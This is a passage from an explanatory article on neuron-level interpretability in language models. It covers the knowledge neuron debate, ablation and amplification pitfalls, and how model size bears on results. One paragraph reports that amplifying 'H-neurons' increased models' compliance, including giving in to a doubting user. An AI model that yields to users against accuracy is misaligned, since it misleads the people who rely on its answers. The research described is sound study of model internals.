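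Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) challenged that added claim in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They found that the same method also locates neurons for grammatical patterns. Few people would say that a model stores a fact when it puts a plural noun after "these". If the method gives the same kind of result for grammar and geography, it probably finds neurons that favor a certain word in a certain setting, whether the reason is a fact or a grammatical rule.

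They also argued that the edits don't behave like changes in knowledge. Suppose an edit makes a model complete "The capital of France is" with "Rome". If the model now treated this as a fact, it should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "France" and place France's government buildings in Rome. An edit that only makes "Rome" more likely after one phrasing would do neither. Both kinds of edit would succeed on the original sentence, so researchers have to test what else changed.

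Balogh reran the location method on the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using 20 factual prompts and taking the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Eight neurons each appeared on the lists for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, whereas neurons that store particular facts should differ between a prompt about Paris and one about Jupiter. Setting each prompt's 20 neurons to zero *raised* the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average.

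Balogh proposes that these neurons push the model toward common words such as "the", and removing them lets through a fact that attention has already supplied. In line with this, switching off attention heads lowered the probability of the right answer, though by only 1.4 points.

The 8-point rise needs explaining, because setting a single neuron with a positive score to zero should lower the answer's probability. Either the lists included neurons with large negative effects, or the neurons' effects changed when all 20 were set to zero together. In both cases, a neuron's high rank on the list is weak evidence that it holds the fact.

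The result doesn't settle the dispute about BERT, as Balogh acknowledges. BERT fills in blanks using the words on both sides, while GPT-2 uses only the words that come before. Balogh also tested only the last layer, where the answer is often already present. Other research has found that MLP layers in the middle of a model do promote correct facts. The dispute has established only that the location method finds neurons that influence an answer. Those neurons could be storing a fact, passing it on, or adjusting the probability of common words.

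### What a switch can show

Switching a neuron on shows whether it can cause an effect, and switching it off shows whether the model needs it on the texts tested. Neither result implies the other. The "dog" neuron can make Llama talk about dogs, but Davies's experiments with high activations don't show whether Llama could discuss dogs just as well without it. Conversely, removing a neuron that has nothing to do with dogs may ruin the answer to a question about dogs if the model needs that neuron for every sentence.

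Switching a neuron off can also make it look less important than it is, because later layers may compensate. Suppose an early neuron has an activation of 1 and adds 2 to the logit of "Paris". A later ReLU neuron receives 1 minus the early neuron's activation as its input, and adds 2 to the same logit for each unit of its own activation. Normally the later neuron receives 0 and stays off. If a researcher sets the early neuron to zero, the later one receives 1 and adds the missing 2. The logit doesn't change, so the early neuron looks irrelevant even though it had been supplying the whole effect. The logit would fall by 2 only if the researcher set both neurons to zero.

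When several neurons carry the same information, a similar problem arises even without such a response. Huang and colleagues could not change GPT-2 XL's answers as intended by swapping one neuron's activation, but swapping the activations of well-chosen groups of neurons had an effect.

The value a researcher chooses also matters. Zero is an extreme value for a neuron whose activation is normally between 2 and 3, and later layers may never have received a stream without that neuron's contribution. Replacing the activation with its average avoids this problem. So does copying the activation from another text, which also ensures that the value is one the neuron actually takes.

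Very high activations are riskier because the model rescales the stream before each layer. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and a neuron's output vector has a length of 1 and is perpendicular to it. At an activation of 3, the new length is the square root of 10² + 3², or about 10.4, and the next layer receives the rest of the stream almost unchanged. At 145, the new length is about 145.3. Rescaling then shrinks everything else in the stream to about 7% of its usual strength, so the model may talk about dogs partly because it can hardly detect anything else.

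Gao and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own results, even though they multiplied activations by no more than 3. In some models, compliance fell at certain factors instead of rising steadily. In Gemma 3 4B, the tendency to give in to a doubting user rose and then declined. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes the model's internal state outside its normal range.

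A convincing case for a neuron's role therefore requires turning the neuron both up and down, to activations that occur on real text, and comparing the effects with those of changing random neurons. It also requires checking that the model keeps its other abilities. None of the cases above meets all of these conditions. The Go neurons come close, because Yin and colleagues compared them with random neurons and tested the model on four other programming languages. But they are a group of 315 neurons, and the researchers only switched them off.

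### How large the tested models are

Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized models. The toxicity experiment and Balogh's test of knowledge neurons used GPT-2, and the "dog" neuron is in a model with 8 billion weights. Davies did not test the versions of that model with 70 billion or 405 billion weights. He says it is unclear whether single specialized neurons become more or less common as models grow. Yin and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion weights. The largest model in any of these studies is Llama 3.3 70B, which was used in the search for H-neurons.

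"Golden Gate Claude" inspired the "dog" experiment and is its closest equivalent in a large commercial model. In 2024, Anthropic fixed an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Because an SAE feature isn't a single neuron, the demonstration doesn't show what Claude's individual neurons do. None of the experiments described here changed single neurons in the largest current models, and outside researchers can't run such experiments on models whose weights the developers keep private.

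Some evidence suggests that single neurons matter less in larger models. Removing a French neuron did far less harm in the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model than in the smallest one. Amplifying the H-neurons also raised compliance less steeply in the three larger models that Gao and colleagues tested (average slope 2.40) than in the three smaller ones (3.03). But the number of H-neurons and their share of the total also varied between models, so size may not be the only cause.
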